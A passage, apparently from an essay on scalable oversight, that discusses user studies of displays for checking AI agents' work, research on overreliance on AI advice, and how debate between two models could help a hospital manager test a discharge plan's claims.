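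In the second study, people checked finished answers using three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to the process.

The third study tested a new display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a display that made the manager faster and more confident but no more accurate could leave her worse off, because she would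 be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

A display can help when it makes checking much easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people worked with a simulated AI system to find the exit of a maze. They were less likely to accept wrong advice when an explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and so did explanations of easy mazes, which people could solve anyway. People also overrelied on the AI system less when a correct answer earned them more money.

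A list of a plan's assumptions tells people what to check but doesn't show whether the assumptions are true. If the early-discharge plan states that "medicines will be ready by nine-thirty", the manager still has to find out whether they will be. A line drawn through a maze, by contrast, works as a certificate, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

### Disputes about what will happen

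Most of these tools work best on claims about numbers, code or documents, but the manager's plans are mostly claims about what people will do. Debate can help people judge some of those claims. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described how two models might help someone choose a holiday by each proposing a destination and criticising the other's.

In a debate over early discharge, the critic might say that the plan won't free any beds before ten. The proposer answers that patients can leave at nine-thirty. The critic says their medicines won't be ready by then, and the proposer disagrees. The manager then looks up when the pharmacy opens. She had remembered to check this on her own, but the debate would have led her to it even if she hadn't.

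The two systems might next disagree about whether relatives can come in the morning. No document contains the answer, but she could spend an afternoon phoning the families of 20 current patients to ask. She might never have thought to call them if the debate had not shown that the plan depends on the answer. If the systems disagree about whether an old man's comfort matters more than another patient's shorter wait, she can decide that herself, since the plan is supposed to follow her judgement on such questions.

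Some disputes can't end this way. If the plan is to close the emergency department and send patients to the next town, the systems may narrow their disagreement to whether that town's hospital will still have enough staff in five years. The manager would understand the question, but she couldn't settle it by looking something up or calling someone.
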